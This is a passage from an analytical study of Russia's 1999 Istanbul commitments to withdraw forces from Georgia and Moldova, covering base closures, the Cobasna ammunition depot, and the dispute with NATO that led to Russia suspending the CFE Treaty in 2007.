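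Russia's peacekeeping argument had some support in the *Joint Statement of the Russian Federation and Georgia*. The two countries had agreed in it that the base would close and that, by the same date, they would settle the use of its facilities, "including the joint utilization". They never reached that settlement, and Russia could not decide the matter alone on Georgian soil. The argument was also weak because the 1994 ceasefire limited the peacekeepers' zone to twelve kilometres on either side of a dividing line, and Gudauta lay more than a hundred kilometres away, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Retention of Gudauta Base* pointed out.

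The Joint Statement also had no provision for checking that a base had closed. On 15 June 2002 four OSCE military experts spent two hours at Gudauta. Russian officers told them that the heavy weapons had gone and that only a support unit for the peacekeepers remained. According to the OSCE press release, the experts had said beforehand that the visit was to prepare for later inspections and was not itself an inspection. Four years later the Russian Foreign Ministry conceded that the experts had no mandate to confirm the withdrawal formally, but claimed that they had "ascertained that the base has been withdrawn", a finding that does not appear in the OSCE release.

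Germany then tried to arrange a proper inspection. Russia would accept one visit, which would settle the question for good. Georgia wanted regular visits, and a leading member of its ruling party also wanted Russia to destroy the runway, according to Civil.ge's *Moscow Comments on Gudauta Base in Abkhazia* (2006). Each side blamed the other for the delay. Russia said Georgia was obstructing work on the inspectors' mandate, but had itself insisted at times that Georgia guarantee the inspectors' safety in territory Georgia did not control. NATO's members supported Georgia and counted Gudauta among the commitments Russia had to fulfil before they would ratify the Adapted Treaty.

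By Russia's figures, about 400 Russians lived at the Gudauta base, half of them serving soldiers and the rest retired personnel and families. The Jamestown Foundation's *Gudauta Base and Unaccounted-For Treaty-Limited Equipment* noted that nobody had been able to verify these figures or look inside the suspected weapons stores. In *The Status of the Istanbul Commitments regarding Georgia*, Georgia's ambassador, Sikharulidze (2007), told a US commission that all of Russia's treaty-limited equipment had left the country, but still called Gudauta "the most significant outstanding issue". In military terms, the dispute was over a couple of hundred soldiers and some helicopters, but it mattered to Georgians because they believed the base had been the main military support for the Abkhaz side in the war.

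### The long talks over Batumi and Akhalkalaki

Russia and Georgia were supposed to agree on the other two bases during 2000, but Russia's chief negotiator, Ilya Klebanov, said Russia needed 12 to 15 years to build housing and other infrastructure for the returning units and did not want to repeat its hurried withdrawal from Germany (Interfax, *RF, Georgia to Sign Agreement on Military Bases Functioning until March 2001*). Georgia wanted the troops out in three years. Russia later proposed 11 years, followed by hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for moving, and eventually came down to eight.

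The talks changed after the Rose Revolution of November 2003, when protests brought Mikheil Saakashvili to power. In 2004 his government regained control of Ajaria, the region around Batumi. On 10 March 2005 the Georgian parliament voted 159 to 0 to give Russia until 15 May to agree on a timetable for closing the bases. If Russia did not, the government was to demand that they close by 1 January 2006, refuse visas to Russian personnel and restrict the movement of their vehicles and equipment. The resolution did not bind the government (RFE/RL, *Georgian Lawmakers Call For Russian Withdrawal*, 2005). Saakashvili added to the pressure by suggesting that he might miss Putin's celebration of the 60th anniversary of victory in the Second World War.

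By late April the two foreign ministers reported progress. The two sides nearly reached a deal in early May, but Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, blocked it, saying he needed more time to house the troops. On 30 May the foreign ministers signed a joint declaration under which Russia would leave Akhalkalaki by the end of 2007 and Batumi during 2008. As a first step, it would remove at least 40 armoured vehicles, half of them tanks, by 1 September 2005 (Civil.ge 2005). Russia then had an estimated 3,000 troops, 80 tanks, 200 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces in Georgia (Arms Control Association, *Deal Reached in Georgia, Russia Dispute*).

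On 31 March 2006 the two defence ministries turned the declaration into a detailed agreement, which applied provisionally from the day they signed it. Civil.ge's *Agreement between the Russian Federation and Georgia* has the English text. Its main terms were these:

- Russia had to remove its heavy equipment from Akhalkalaki by the end of 2006 and leave the base by 1 October 2007, or by 31 December if the weather caused delays. It had to leave Batumi during 2008.
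- Until then both bases could operate only "in the regime of withdrawal". Russia could not replace their weapons or ammunition, and its soldiers could fire only light weapons, at places that Georgia chose.
- Both governments would look for outside money to pay for transport.
- They would also set up a joint antiterrorist centre, using some of the staff and buildings at Batumi.

In the agreement's preamble, Russia and Georgia described their 1999 statement as "an integral part of the Final Act". Russia thus reaffirmed that the Georgian bases were connected to the treaty documents while it objected to NATO's condition. The agreement did not cover Gudauta, and the Georgian opposition attacked the government for not including inspections there.

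Georgia made concessions too. In a second agreement, it let Russia send supplies across its territory to the Russian base at Gyumri in Armenia for five years. Georgia's defence minister called both this and the three-year timetable for the bases compromises, according to Civil.ge (2006). Opposition politicians feared that the antiterrorist centre would let Russian special forces stay in Batumi, but the two countries never built it.

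The withdrawal continued despite a serious crisis in September 2006, when Georgia arrested four Russian officers as spies and Russia cut transport and postal links and deported hundreds of Georgians. The Duma still ratified the agreements on 6 October, as Kakachia records in *End of Russian military bases in Georgia*. The last Russian troops in Tbilisi left that December. Russia handed over Akhalkalaki on 27 June 2007, three months early, and Batumi on 13 November. The last train left Batumi two days later, about a year ahead of schedule.

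### Why Russia left

Vaziani is the best evidence that the Istanbul commitments and the hope of ratification influenced Russia. Russia gave up this valuable base on time, to a Georgian government that had little means of forcing it out. Russia still wanted the Adapted Treaty in 2005, mainly because of the Baltic states. But NATO had demanded the withdrawals since December 2000, and for more than four years this produced no agreement on Batumi and Akhalkalaki. In July 2007 Russia gave notice that it would suspend the 1990 Treaty, and it then emptied Batumi ahead of schedule. By that point it can hardly have been hurrying to secure ratification. It may have wanted to show that it kept its promises, since its Foreign Ministry cited the withdrawal as proof of a "responsible and constructive stance".

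Georgian pressure fits the timing better. Socor (2007), in *Georgian Flag Raised over Akhalkalaki*, argues that the change of government and the recovery of Ajaria fundamentally changed the talks. Both bases lay deep inside territory that Tbilisi now controlled, so Georgia could isolate or even blockade them. Kakachia (2008), in *An End to Russian Military Bases in Georgia?*, gives the same explanation in almost the same words, so it adds little independent support, and neither author quotes a Russian official saying so. Still, Russia agreed to a timetable within three months of the parliament's ultimatum. RIA Novosti's *Russia completed troop withdrawal from Georgia a year early* (2007) also reports that Russia sped up the withdrawal after tensions with Georgia rose. Gudauta supports this explanation too, because Georgia could put no pressure on a base in Abkhazia, and Russia kept it despite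 having promised to close it by a fixed date.

Money affected the pace of the talks more than their result. Western governments helped to pay for the removals in 2000, and Russia cited the cost of rehousing its troops until the last weeks before the 2005 deal. But Russia then set aside 2.166 billion roubles of its own, worth under $80 million at the time, according to *Agreements Signed on Russian Military Withdrawal from Georgia* (Socor, 2006). It emptied both bases within two and a half years of the declaration, so Klebanov's figure of 12 to 15 years looks like a bargaining position.

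The bases' low military value made it easier to leave. A week before the declaration, Putin told journalists that they were "not bases, but just places where Soviet soldiers were always located", and that the General Staff saw no security interest in them. Klimchuk (2005), in *Georgia, Russia inch close to troop withdrawal accord*, thought Russia's leaders were preparing the public for a withdrawal, so the remark is weak evidence of what they had believed earlier. Russia did care who might replace it, and asked Georgia to ban foreign troops by law, but Georgia refused (Peuch 2005, *Georgia*). If the bases had little value in 2005, they probably had little in 2001 as well, when Russia was asking to keep them for another 14 years.

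Georgian pressure therefore best explains why Russia settled in 2005. The Istanbul commitments helped by giving Georgia a written promise to cite, and the Russian Foreign Ministry acknowledged that Georgia had based its demands on them. NATO's refusal to ratify probably mattered most in 2000 and 2001, when Russia had fixed deadlines to meet and could still expect NATO to ratify soon in return.

### The war of August 2008

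Nine months after the last train left Batumi, Georgia tried to retake South Ossetia, its other breakaway region. Russian troops drove the Georgian army back in a five-day war and pushed further into Georgia. On 26 August Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. Two days later the Georgian parliament declared the Russian troops "occupiers" and told the government to annul every agreement that allowed them in the country, as Asia-Plus (2008) reported. This ended whatever consent Georgia had given to the peacekeepers.

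Russia also brought heavy weapons back. In its *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011), the U.S. Department of State concluded from Russian data that the two regions contained a considerable amount of treaty-limited equipment. The equipment had almost certainly come from two units in Russia's own flank zone, so moving it reduced Russia's holdings in that zone.

Until the 2008 war, Russia and Georgia both accepted that Georgia was the host state and argued over what it had agreed to. Afterwards Russia treated the Abkhaz and South Ossetian authorities as the hosts and signed agreements with them for permanent bases. Every other party to the 1990 Treaty still regarded both regions as part of Georgia, so the US State Department considered the Russian presence a continuing violation of Article IV(5), which requires the host state's consent. In its view, the article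 covers troops as well as the five types of equipment the treaty limits.

The Adapted Treaty's stronger consent rule would not have resolved the dispute over Russian forces in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, because it protects only a "State Party" and neither territory was one. If the territories belong to Georgia, Russia needed Georgia's consent for every tank there, but if they are independent, as Russia maintains, the rule does not apply to them. Russia's promise to leave Gudauta had also become far harder to keep, because Russia would now have to remove a garrison from what it called an allied state.

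According to DFRLab's *Russia expands its strategic footprint in occupied Abkhazia* (2025), Gudauta now houses Russia's 7th Military Base, with artillery and air force equipment, and satellite images show that Russia finished a 2,000-square-metre building there in early 2025. Russia is also expanding a naval base at Ochamchire, further down the Abkhaz coast and about 30 kilometres from Georgian-controlled territory.

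## Moldova: equipment removed, troops and ammunition left, 1999–2026

Transnistria, also spelled Transdniestria, is a narrow strip of Moldova along the Ukrainian border. Factory directors and local Soviet officials proclaimed it a separate republic in September 1990, as Moldova moved towards independence and some Moldovans called for reunification with Romania. According to the International Crisis Group's *Moldova* (2004), officers of the Soviet 14th Army gave weapons to workers' militias there. Moldova lost control of the region in a short war in 1992. No state recognises Transnistria, but it has its own president, army and police. All of Russia's military sites in Moldova were there, so to keep its Istanbul promises to Moldova, Russia had to remove weapons from a region whose leaders wanted to keep them.

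Russia promised to withdraw all its forces by the end of 2002, a year after the deadline for its treaty-limited equipment. Keeping that promise also meant emptying a huge ammunition depot near the village of Cobasna, because the governments involved assumed that most of the remaining troops could leave only after the ammunition did.

| | Around 1999 | What left | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
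| Treaty-limited equipment | 364 pieces | All of it by 14 November 2001 | None |
| Ammunition at Cobasna | About 42,000 tonnes | About 22,000 tonnes, 2001–2004 | About 14,000 tonnes in 2026, by Moldova's estimate |
| Troops | About 2,600 | About half by 2003 | About 1,500 in 2020; a Moldovan politician put the number at 300 in 2026 |

### The equipment leaves, 2001

William Hill, an American diplomat, headed the OSCE's mission in Moldova from 1999 to 2001 and from 2003 to 2006. He describes the removals in *Diplomacy and Arms Reduction*. Russia had little money after its 1998 financial crash, so the OSCE set up a voluntary fund to help pay for them. The United States made a substantial contribution, and Hill toured European capitals, raising some $30 million.

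The donors wanted to be sure that their money would not disappear into the Russian budget. Late in 2000 Hill spent almost a week at the Foreign Ministry in Moscow, negotiating with about two dozen officers and lawyers. They had to agree how much the fund would pay to destroy a tank or ship it home, and who would check the work. They chose OSCE staff to inspect it in Moldova and staff from NATO's arms control unit to inspect it in Russia. Hill and a Russian deputy defence minister, Vladimir Isakov, signed an agreement on financing and monitoring at the end of May 2001, according to *The OSCE Mission to Moldova* (2004) by Claus Neukirch, who was later the mission's spokesman and then its head.

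Transnistria's leaders considered the weapons their inheritance from the Soviet Union and wanted compensation for them. Crowds hanged Hill and the Russian commander in effigy. Prosecutors in Tiraspol, the regional capital, investigated the commander, and protesters besieged the OSCE's office. Hill credits Isakov's ministry and Yevgeny Primakov, a former prime minister acting as Putin's envoy, with overcoming the resistance.

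Russia finished its weapons reductions in Moldova on 14 November 2001, more than six weeks early. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Weapons Reductions in Moldova* (2001) lists 108 tanks, 131 armoured combat vehicles and 125 artillery pieces. Russia destroyed all the tanks, 83 of the vehicles and 48 of the artillery pieces, and took the rest home. Hill gives a total of more than 500 heavy weapons, perhaps because he includes some that the treaty did not count.

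Russia had now removed all the equipment it held in Moldova that counted toward the treaty's ceilings. NATO's remaining demands there concerned ammunition and soldiers. Transnistria also held some treaty-limited equipment that nobody had accounted for, which the Russian delegation refused to discuss at the 2006 review conference, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor.

### The ammunition trains

The Soviet army opened the Cobasna depot in 1949 and later filled it with ammunition from Warsaw Pact countries. Ceslav Ciobanu, a former Moldovan ambassador to Washington, estimated that emptying it would take about 150 trains.

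Russia and the OSCE agreed on a plan for the ammunition in October 2001, but the Transnistrian authorities began obstructing it the next month. They also refused to let in the machines that the OSCE fund had bought to destroy ammunition on site. The OSCE (2002) reported that an American detonation chamber reached Moldova on 13 April 2002 and a German kiln on 24 June. Both were still at a local airport at the end of the year, and nobody ever used them. RFE/RL reported in spring 2002 that the whole job would cost about $40 million and that the fund had already collected $24 million, so a lack of money did not stop the work that year.

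Russia then offered Transnistria debt relief. On 25 September 2002 Isakov and Transnistria's president, Igor Smirnov, signed a protocol that cut the region's gas debt by $100 million, half from the principal and half from penalties, according to Interfax's *Convoy with Russian weapons, hardware leaves Trans-Dnestr region*. In return, Smirnov promised to let the trains leave. One left soon afterwards, the first in about ten months. Ciobanu calculated that at this rate the last would leave in 122 years. By the end of 2002 eight trainloads had gone and about 100 remained, according to the Arms Control Association's *An Extra Year for Russian Withdrawal from Moldova*.

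### The extension of December 2002

When the OSCE states met in Porto on 6 and 7 December 2002, Russia was clearly going to miss its deadline for withdrawing all its forces. The states welcomed Russia's "intention" to finish by 31 December 2003, "provided necessary conditions are in place". Neukirch writes that American and Russian diplomats negotiated most of this text without Moldova's agreement. Moldova could only attach a statement that the conditions were purely technical and could never be political. A few days later it complained that the methods used to obtain its consent were "unprecedented for our Organization". Hill also writes, in the Wilson Center's *Putin on Moldova*, that the United States played a key part in blunting Moldova's objections.

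The United States thus helped to loosen one of the Istanbul commitments two weeks after joining its allies at Prague in demanding that Russia fulfil them. Russia used the Porto wording within months, blaming a delay on customs problems and calling their solution a necessary condition for withdrawal. Neukirch concludes that the Porto text left the Istanbul commitments in force but weakened them considerably.

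Even so, most of the ammunition ever removed from Cobasna left in 2003. On 27 February the European Union imposed visa restrictions on 17 Transnistrian leaders. In early March a delegation from the Russian gas company Gazprom offered to cancel $100 million of debt, the sum Isakov had already promised. On 5 March the region's parliament recommended allowing the ammunition to be removed, and by June Russia had taken out 35 per cent of the remaining ammunition and equipment. Neukirch attributes the breakthrough to the visa restrictions and the debt offer, and does not mention the Adapted Treaty as a reason.

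In June the Transnistrians stopped the trains for a month because the debt relief had not arrived. Even so, 40 trains had left that year by December, 31 of them carrying ammunition, according to Interfax's *New ammo train leaves Transdnestria for Russia*. The Russian Defence Ministry said that half of the 42,000 tonnes had gone and that it could remove the rest in a little over four months.

Neukirch had already seen why the second half would be harder. The first trains took ammunition that the Russian army could still use. Much of the rest was obsolete for Russia, which would have to pay to store or destroy it. The Transnistrian army had older Soviet weapons and could use the ammunition or sell it. The donors would pay to transport it or destroy it in Transnistria, but had not offered to pay for destroying it in Russia. Transnistria would not allow anyone to destroy it on its territory.

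### The Kozak memorandum

In February 2003 Moldova's president, Vladimir Voronin, proposed that Moldova and Transnistria write a federal constitution together. The official mediators, Russia, Ukraine and the OSCE, spent about five months drafting a plan for the new state. Meanwhile Dmitry Kozak, the deputy head of Putin's administration, negotiated a different plan, travelling between Tiraspol and Chisinau, the Moldovan capital. Hill learned of it from the Moldovans and the Transnistrians, who both gave him copies of the draft. When he suggested combining the two plans, Kozak told him the Moldovans wanted to keep them separate, Voronin told him the Russians did, and Hill never found out who was telling the truth.

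In mid-November Kozak gave Hill a text that both sides had accepted. The OSCE thought the proposed federation had serious flaws and decided neither to support the plan nor to oppose it. Two days before the signing, Hill received a new version with three extra articles, on security arrangements, peacekeeping guarantees and a Russian troop presence until 2020.

Several Western governments objected to the plan. On 24 November the OSCE's chairman told Voronin that OSCE members had not reached a consensus to support it (OSCE, 2003). There were also mass demonstrations against it in Moldova. Early on the morning of the planned signing, Voronin telephoned Putin and backed out.

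Putin said in December 2020 that the West had blocked a settlement that would have led to the withdrawal of Russian troops. Hill agrees that Western objections contributed but cannot say how much, and Voronin himself has downplayed them. The International Crisis Group saw the memorandum as an attempt to prolong Russia's military presence "in a peacekeeping guise". Putin's description is accurate in that the memorandum set an end date for that presence, but the date was seventeen years later than the one Russia had accepted at Porto.

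### Who stopped the trains?

Hill blames the end of the removals on the dispute over the memorandum, but the trains did not stop at once. At the end of December the Transnistrian administration suspended them until 8 January, according to Interfax's *OSCE Moldovan mission hopes suspension of Russian arms pullout temporary* (2003). The last one left on 25 March 2004. According to IPN's *Another 20,000 tonnes of Soviet munitions need to be removed from Moldova*, Russia suspended the process that year. Transnistria also had an older grievance, because in late 2003 it was still waiting for its debt relief. But it had blocked the trains several times before, and each time Russian pressure or an offer of money had got them moving again. In 2004 Russia probably no longer tried to restart them.

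American officials had long doubted that Transnistria could delay Russia's withdrawal by itself. The Kennan Institute's *The 1999 OSCE Istanbul Summit Decisions on Moldova and Georgia* (2002) records a seminar on the subject in Washington that October. Rudolf Perina of the State Department found it hard to believe that Smirnov could stop a power like Russia from keeping a commitment. Todd Stewart, a former ambassador to Moldova, called the idea "laughable". Hill said that the resistance was real but that Russian officials somehow overcame it every year just before the OSCE's ministerial meetings. He thought the main obstacle was in Moscow, because Transnistria had allies in the Duma and the Russian government rarely kept up the pressure for long.

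Some Moldovan politicians were not pressing for a quick withdrawal either. Ciobanu quoted the leader of the governing Communists in parliament, who wanted the Russian troops to stay until the two sides had signed a federal agreement.

Hill and Craig Dunkerley, who had helped negotiate the Istanbul commitments, told the seminar that the link with the Adapted Treaty had worked. Dunkerley recalled that when diplomats raised the 14th Army at the OSCE in the early 1990s, they were told it was a bilateral matter. Once the issue became part of the treaty talks, other governments could intervene. Hill said the link gave Russian leaders a stronger reason to act.

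Both men had helped carry out the policy they were judging, but the removal of the equipment in 2001 supports their view. Russia had made general promises to withdraw since 1992 and had always found reasons to delay. It met the 2001 deadline, but by then it also had Western money and a fixed date, so the treaty's effect cannot be separated from the effects of the other two. The evidence after March 2004 is less favourable to their view, because NATO kept its condition in place and no more trains departed.

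### Did the promise include peacekeepers?

Russia also argued that some of its soldiers were entitled to stay. It held that the 1992 ceasefire agreement, which had created the joint peacekeeping force, covered its peacekeepers. The force patrolled a zone about twelve kilometres deep on each side of the river Dniester. At the 2006 review conference, the Russian delegation added that Russian troops were guarding the ammunition and were in Moldova under bilateral arrangements. Moldova and NATO answered that Russia had promised to withdraw all its forces. In a later summit communiqué, quoted by Report.ge, NATO called on Russia to withdraw the forces it keeps in Moldova, Georgia and Ukraine "without their consent".

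The Istanbul text, which makes no exception for peacekeepers, supports Moldova and NATO. Russia's argument would not have covered most of its troops in any case. In mid-2003 it had 1,288 soldiers in Transnistria, of whom only 500 to 600 were peacekeepers. Soldiers from the main Russian contingent rotated through peacekeeping duty, so Russia had no separate peacekeeping unit to leave behind when the rest went home. The depot would have needed guards only until the ammunition was removed, which the Defence Ministry itself estimated could be done within months.

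Russia's stronger argument was that someone had to keep the peace. Neukirch thought it would be reckless to leave the zone to the two former enemies alone, and Hill asked the seminar who would replace the Russians the day after they left. The Dutch government, which chaired the OSCE in 2003, favoured a force led by the European Union that could include a strong Russian contingent. Russian politicians wanted Russia to have the leading role, and the force was never created. A complete withdrawal therefore depended in practice on progress in settling the conflict, although the leaders at Istanbul had set no such condition. Russia had wanted this link from the start. Within months of the summit it had returned to a policy of "synchronization", under which its troops would leave only after a political settlement, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *OSCE Challenged by Moscow and Tiraspol in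 Moldova*.

### What remains in 2026

More than 30 OSCE ambassadors visited the depot on 13 November 2006, according to RFE/RL's *OSCE Visits Russian Military Depot In Transdniester* (2006). The OSCE has had no access since. For years the usual estimate was that 20,000 tonnes of ammunition remained, and Neukirch still gave that figure in 2019, in Moldpres' *Some ammunition at Cobasna depot from Transnistrian region to be destroyed* (2019). Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had said on a visit to Chisinau that August that Russia was willing to start disposing of it.

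Moldova's intelligence agencies published a much lower estimate in the Security and Intelligence Service's *Cobasna* (2026). They put the stock at about 14,000 tonnes, of which only 2,800 tonnes are explosives and the rest is casings, packaging and other inert material. The ammunition is spread over 42 stores, 80 to 200 metres apart. The agencies therefore expect an accident to cause a series of smaller explosions, with serious damage no more than two kilometres away.

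They drew on satellite images, informants, intercepted communications and old OSCE reports. If the depot held 42,000 tonnes at the start and 22,000 were removed under OSCE monitoring, about 6,000 tonnes have disappeared since. Igor Grosu, the speaker of the Moldovan parliament, suggested that Russian and Transnistrian forces had used some of the stock in exercises, according to Moldpres' *Moldovan parliament speaker says ammunition at Cobasna used by Russia as argument*, but he still spoke of about 20,000 tonnes. Russia has repeatedly cited the danger of the depot as a reason to keep troops there, so a high figure helps Russia and a low one helps Moldova. Nobody can confirm either figure without an inspection.

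Estimates of the number of troops differ even more. Hill estimated about 1,500 after Putin's remarks of December 2020. Grosu said in August 2026 that about 300 "strictly Russian military personnel" were left. His wording suggests that he excluded locally recruited soldiers, in which case the two figures do not cover the same people.

Moldova now demands that Russian troops leave regardless of what the depot contains. Valeriu Chiveri, the deputy prime minister responsible for Transnistria, repeated this demand in September 2026 and also called for the region to be demilitarised (Moldpres, *Chisinau maintains position on withdrawal of Russian troops*). A 2005 Moldovan law required Russian forces to leave before the region received any legal status, whereas Russia wants the status settled first. Moldovan governments neglected this law for years (Socor, 2023, *Moldova Extricates From Russian-Dominated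 Process of Negotiations on Transnistria (Part Two)*), but by early 2023 they were again calling for an unconditional withdrawal.

Other governments have made the same demand. Elina Valtonen, the Finnish foreign minister who chaired the OSCE in 2025, called on Russia to leave "immediately and unconditionally", according to The Public's *OSCE calls on Russia to immediately withdraw its troops from Transnistria*. She also offered to send experts to inspect the depot and dispose of the ammunition. Sixteen states in a south-east European defence group called for the unconditional withdrawal of Russian troops and equipment from Transnistria at a meeting in Slovenia that ended on 1 December 2026. It was the first time the group's declaration had named Moldova (Popa, 2026, *Moldova apare pentru prima dată în declarația privind retragerea necondiționată*).

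## Russia's rejection of the condition and its 2007 suspension

By early 2007 Russia had taken all its treaty-limited equipment out of Moldova and was emptying its last two bases in Georgian-controlled territory, but no NATO state had ratified the Adapted Treaty. At the 2006 review conference Russia had proposed applying the new limits provisionally until everyone ratified, but failed to win agreement. Lachowski recounts in *Conventional arms control* (2008) that Russian officials, after years of urging NATO to ratify, then began to argue that the 1990 Treaty had itself become unworkable.

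### Russia's case

Russia mainly argued that its promises on Georgia and Moldova had no legal connection to the Adapted Treaty. In June 2007 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called NATO's linkage "artificial" and said it reflected political rather than legal considerations, according to World Politics Review's *Extraordinary Conference Fails to Achieve Agreement on CFE Treaty Dispute*. Putin repeated in April 2008 that "there is no legal link", as Boese reported in *Russia Unflinching on CFE Treaty Suspension* (2008).

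Russia also maintained that it had already kept every promise concerning the treaty. It said that any remaining promises were a matter for bilateral talks with Georgia and Moldova, and that its soldiers in Transnistria were peacekeepers whom the treaty did not cover (Peuch, 2007, *Russia*). This position had some basis, because the treaty's ceilings count only equipment.

Russia argued that the NATO states had broken a promise of their own. All thirty parties had pledged in the Final Act to move "expeditiously" towards ratification, and Russia had ratified in 2004. In a statement sent to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the Foreign Ministry accused its Western partners of using "far-fetched pretexts" to block the Adapted Treaty for more than seven years (Loshchinin, 2007, *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*).

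Finally, Russia complained that the treaty was unfair. Putin told parliament in April 2007 that, because of the delay, the treaty meant only that "we face restrictions on deploying conventional forces on our own territory". He was referring to the flank limits, which Russia had wanted to abolish since 1993, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. The Foreign Ministry said that these limits hindered the fight against terrorism. It also said that NATO had added so many members that together they exceeded the limits the 1990 Treaty set for one alliance.

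Whether NATO had outgrown its limit depends on whether one counts the equipment its members were allowed or the equipment they had. The 1990 Treaty allowed each alliance 78,800 pieces of equipment in all. With the newcomers' quotas added, NATO members were entitled to more than that, but they held less in total.

### The package argument

Daniel Fried, the US assistant secretary of state for Europe, answered these complaints in Vienna on 12 June 2007, at an emergency conference that Russia had requested. Fried said in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2007) that when the parties signed the Adapted Treaty, NATO and Russia had developed "a package of measures", which included the Russian promises about troops and ammunition. He said that the Adapted Treaty addressed many Russian concerns and that NATO wanted it in force, but that the allies would also keep faith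 with Georgia and Moldova. When a journalist asked about Russia's claim that it had no unfulfilled commitments, Fried replied that no one else thought so.

Fried applied the same reasoning to the flank limits. The 1990 Treaty and the Adapted Treaty were a package too, he said, in which "everyone gave something; everyone got something". The limits also protected Turkey, which did not want large numbers of Russian tanks nearby, so Russia could not expect the others to lift them just because it asked. He proposed that Russia first settle the questions of Gudauta and Transnistria, that the NATO states then ratify, and that the parties discuss the flanks only after that.

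Fried was flexible about how Russia might meet its commitments. A neutral team could inspect Gudauta, and an international force that included Russians could take over peacekeeping in Transnistria. But when a journalist asked whether the NATO states would then ratify automatically, he said only that he saw no obstacle to moving "quite promptly" and that he could not speak for European governments. Russia would have had to act first without a firm promise of ratification.

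Fried was right about the flank limits in the treaty in force, which applied to Norway and Turkey as well as Russia. He was less accurate about the Adapted Treaty, which kept flank limits only for Russia and Ukraine, as IFSH noted. Russia therefore had a real grievance, which Ukraine shared, but it had negotiated and ratified these limits itself. Boese reported that by 2008 Russia wanted to be free of them while keeping the zone limits on Norway, Turkey and Georgia, so it is hard to see its demand as a request for equal treatment.

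Some Russians doubted that the limits mattered much. Lachowski cites the Russian analyst Khramchikhin, who pointed out in August 2007 that Russia was not using its full quotas and that NATO had reduced its forces in Europe. If the treaty collapsed, he wrote, NATO could increase its superiority over Russia from two or three times to ten or fifteen times.

### What the Final Act supports

The Final Act, published by the OSCE, supports part of each side's case. The thirty states qualified their promise to ratify quickly, but the qualification concerned "full and continued implementation of the Treaty", meaning the 1990 Treaty. The same clause noted Russia's commitment to agreed levels of equipment and did not mention Georgia or Moldova. Russia could fairly say that the only requirement mentioned alongside ratification was compliance with the existing limits, and NATO's leaders had accepted in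 2002 that Russia was back at the agreed levels.

Russia overstated its case, however, when it told the OSCE on 12 December 2007 that NATO's demands had "nothing at all to do with the CFE Treaty" (OSCE, *533rd Plenary Meeting of the Forum*, 2007). The promise to close Gudauta is in an annex to the Final Act, and the thirty parties, including Russia, welcomed it in the main text. The terms may have been settled bilaterally, but the parties chose to record them in a treaty document.

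The promise on Moldova is less closely tied to the treaty. In the Final Act, the parties welcomed Russia's commitment to remove its treaty-limited equipment "in the context of its commitment referred to in paragraph 19" of the Summit Declaration. Paragraph 19 contains the wider promise to withdraw all Russian forces, which the Final Act does not repeat. Russia could therefore argue that the states, as treaty parties, had asked it to remove only the equipment, which it had done by November 2001. NATO could answer that the parties would have had no reason to mention paragraph 19 if they had thought it irrelevant.

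NATO had another argument, which Fried did not use in Vienna. The 1990 Treaty already required the host state's consent, so if Russian troops were in Moldova without it, Russia was arguably failing to implement the treaty fully, and the qualification in the ratification clause would apply. This argument holds only if the consent rule covers troops as well as equipment, as the US State Department later maintained.

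Both sides were also selective about political promises. Russia dismissed its promises to withdraw as having no legal link to the treaty, yet complained that NATO had broken its equally political promise to ratify quickly. The allies held Russia to the Istanbul package while delaying their own part of it, and in spring 2008 they were still offering to begin their national ratification procedures. Eight years of waiting can hardly count as quick, so NATO has to argue that Russia's failure excused its own.

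### Whether NATO was free to refuse

The NATO states could lawfully refuse to ratify the adapted treaty, whether because of Chechnya, Moldova or an unrelated dispute. A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification has no duty to ratify it, and needs no reason to refuse. Otherwise there would be no point in asking parliaments for their approval.

A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main international agreement on how treaties work. An ally that had built up its tanks far beyond its future ceilings might have breached it. Delaying ratification did not breach it, and NATO's members held much less equipment than the Adapted Treaty would have allowed.

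Article 18 also applies to a state that has already ratified, as Russia had, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". By 2007 Russia could plausibly have argued that the delay had released it from this duty. But that argument would have applied only to the Adapted Treaty, and Russia would still have had to observe the 1990 Treaty, which was in force.

### From Putin's address to the Vienna conference

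In March 2007 Russia gave the other parties a list of complaints. It asked NATO to explain what "full implementation" of the Istanbul commitments meant, so that the allies could not keep adding requirements.

Putin made the dispute public in his annual address to parliament on 26 April. He proposed a moratorium on Russia's implementation of the treaty "until all NATO countries ratify it and start to strictly adhere to it", according to RIA Novosti's *Putin proposes moratorium on CFE treaty* (2007). An American embassy cable published in Scoop's *Putin's State of the Federation Address* records that the proposal drew the loudest applause of the speech.

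Putin's announcement was unclear. A Kremlin source told reporters that Russia would withdraw if nothing changed, and Lavrov also spoke of withdrawal that day. Two weeks later, NATO's spokesman said the details were still unclear. On 21 May, a Russian official said that the moratorium was "not immediate" and would follow only if NATO did not respond positively, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Casts Doubt on Conventional Arms Pact*. Meanwhile, Russia kept sending notifications and accepted an inspection.

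On 28 May Russia requested an extraordinary conference, which any party to the treaty may request in "exceptional circumstances". It cited NATO's enlargement and "foot-dragging on ratification", according to the OSCE's *Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties to the CFE Treaty* (2007). The conference opened in Vienna on 12 June and lasted four days. Russia's chief delegate, Anatoly Antonov, brought a timetable of demands, which the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* called an "ultimatum". The table combines the dates in Lachowski's account with the details in Peuch's.

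| Russia's demand | Date | Connection with ratification |
|---|---|---|
| All parties ratify the Adapted Treaty, or apply it provisionally from 1 July 2008 | Start by 1 October 2007, finish by 15 June 2008 | This was the ratification demand |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accept limits | Take part by 1 October 2007, accede by 1 March 2008 | Indirect: only the Adapted Treaty let new states join |
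| The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia keep to the lower territorial ceilings they promised in 1999 | 15 June 2008 | Indirect: they had agreed to do so once the Adapted Treaty was in force |
| Six former Warsaw Pact members move to the Western group under the 1990 Treaty | 1 October 2007 | None |
| NATO states lower their limits to compensate for enlargement | In stages, from 1 January to 15 June 2008 | None: a new concession |
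| The parties abolish Russia's flank limits | 15 June 2008 | None: a change to the Adapted Treaty |
| The parties define "substantial combat forces" and refrain from additional deployments of them abroad | 1 October 2008 | None |
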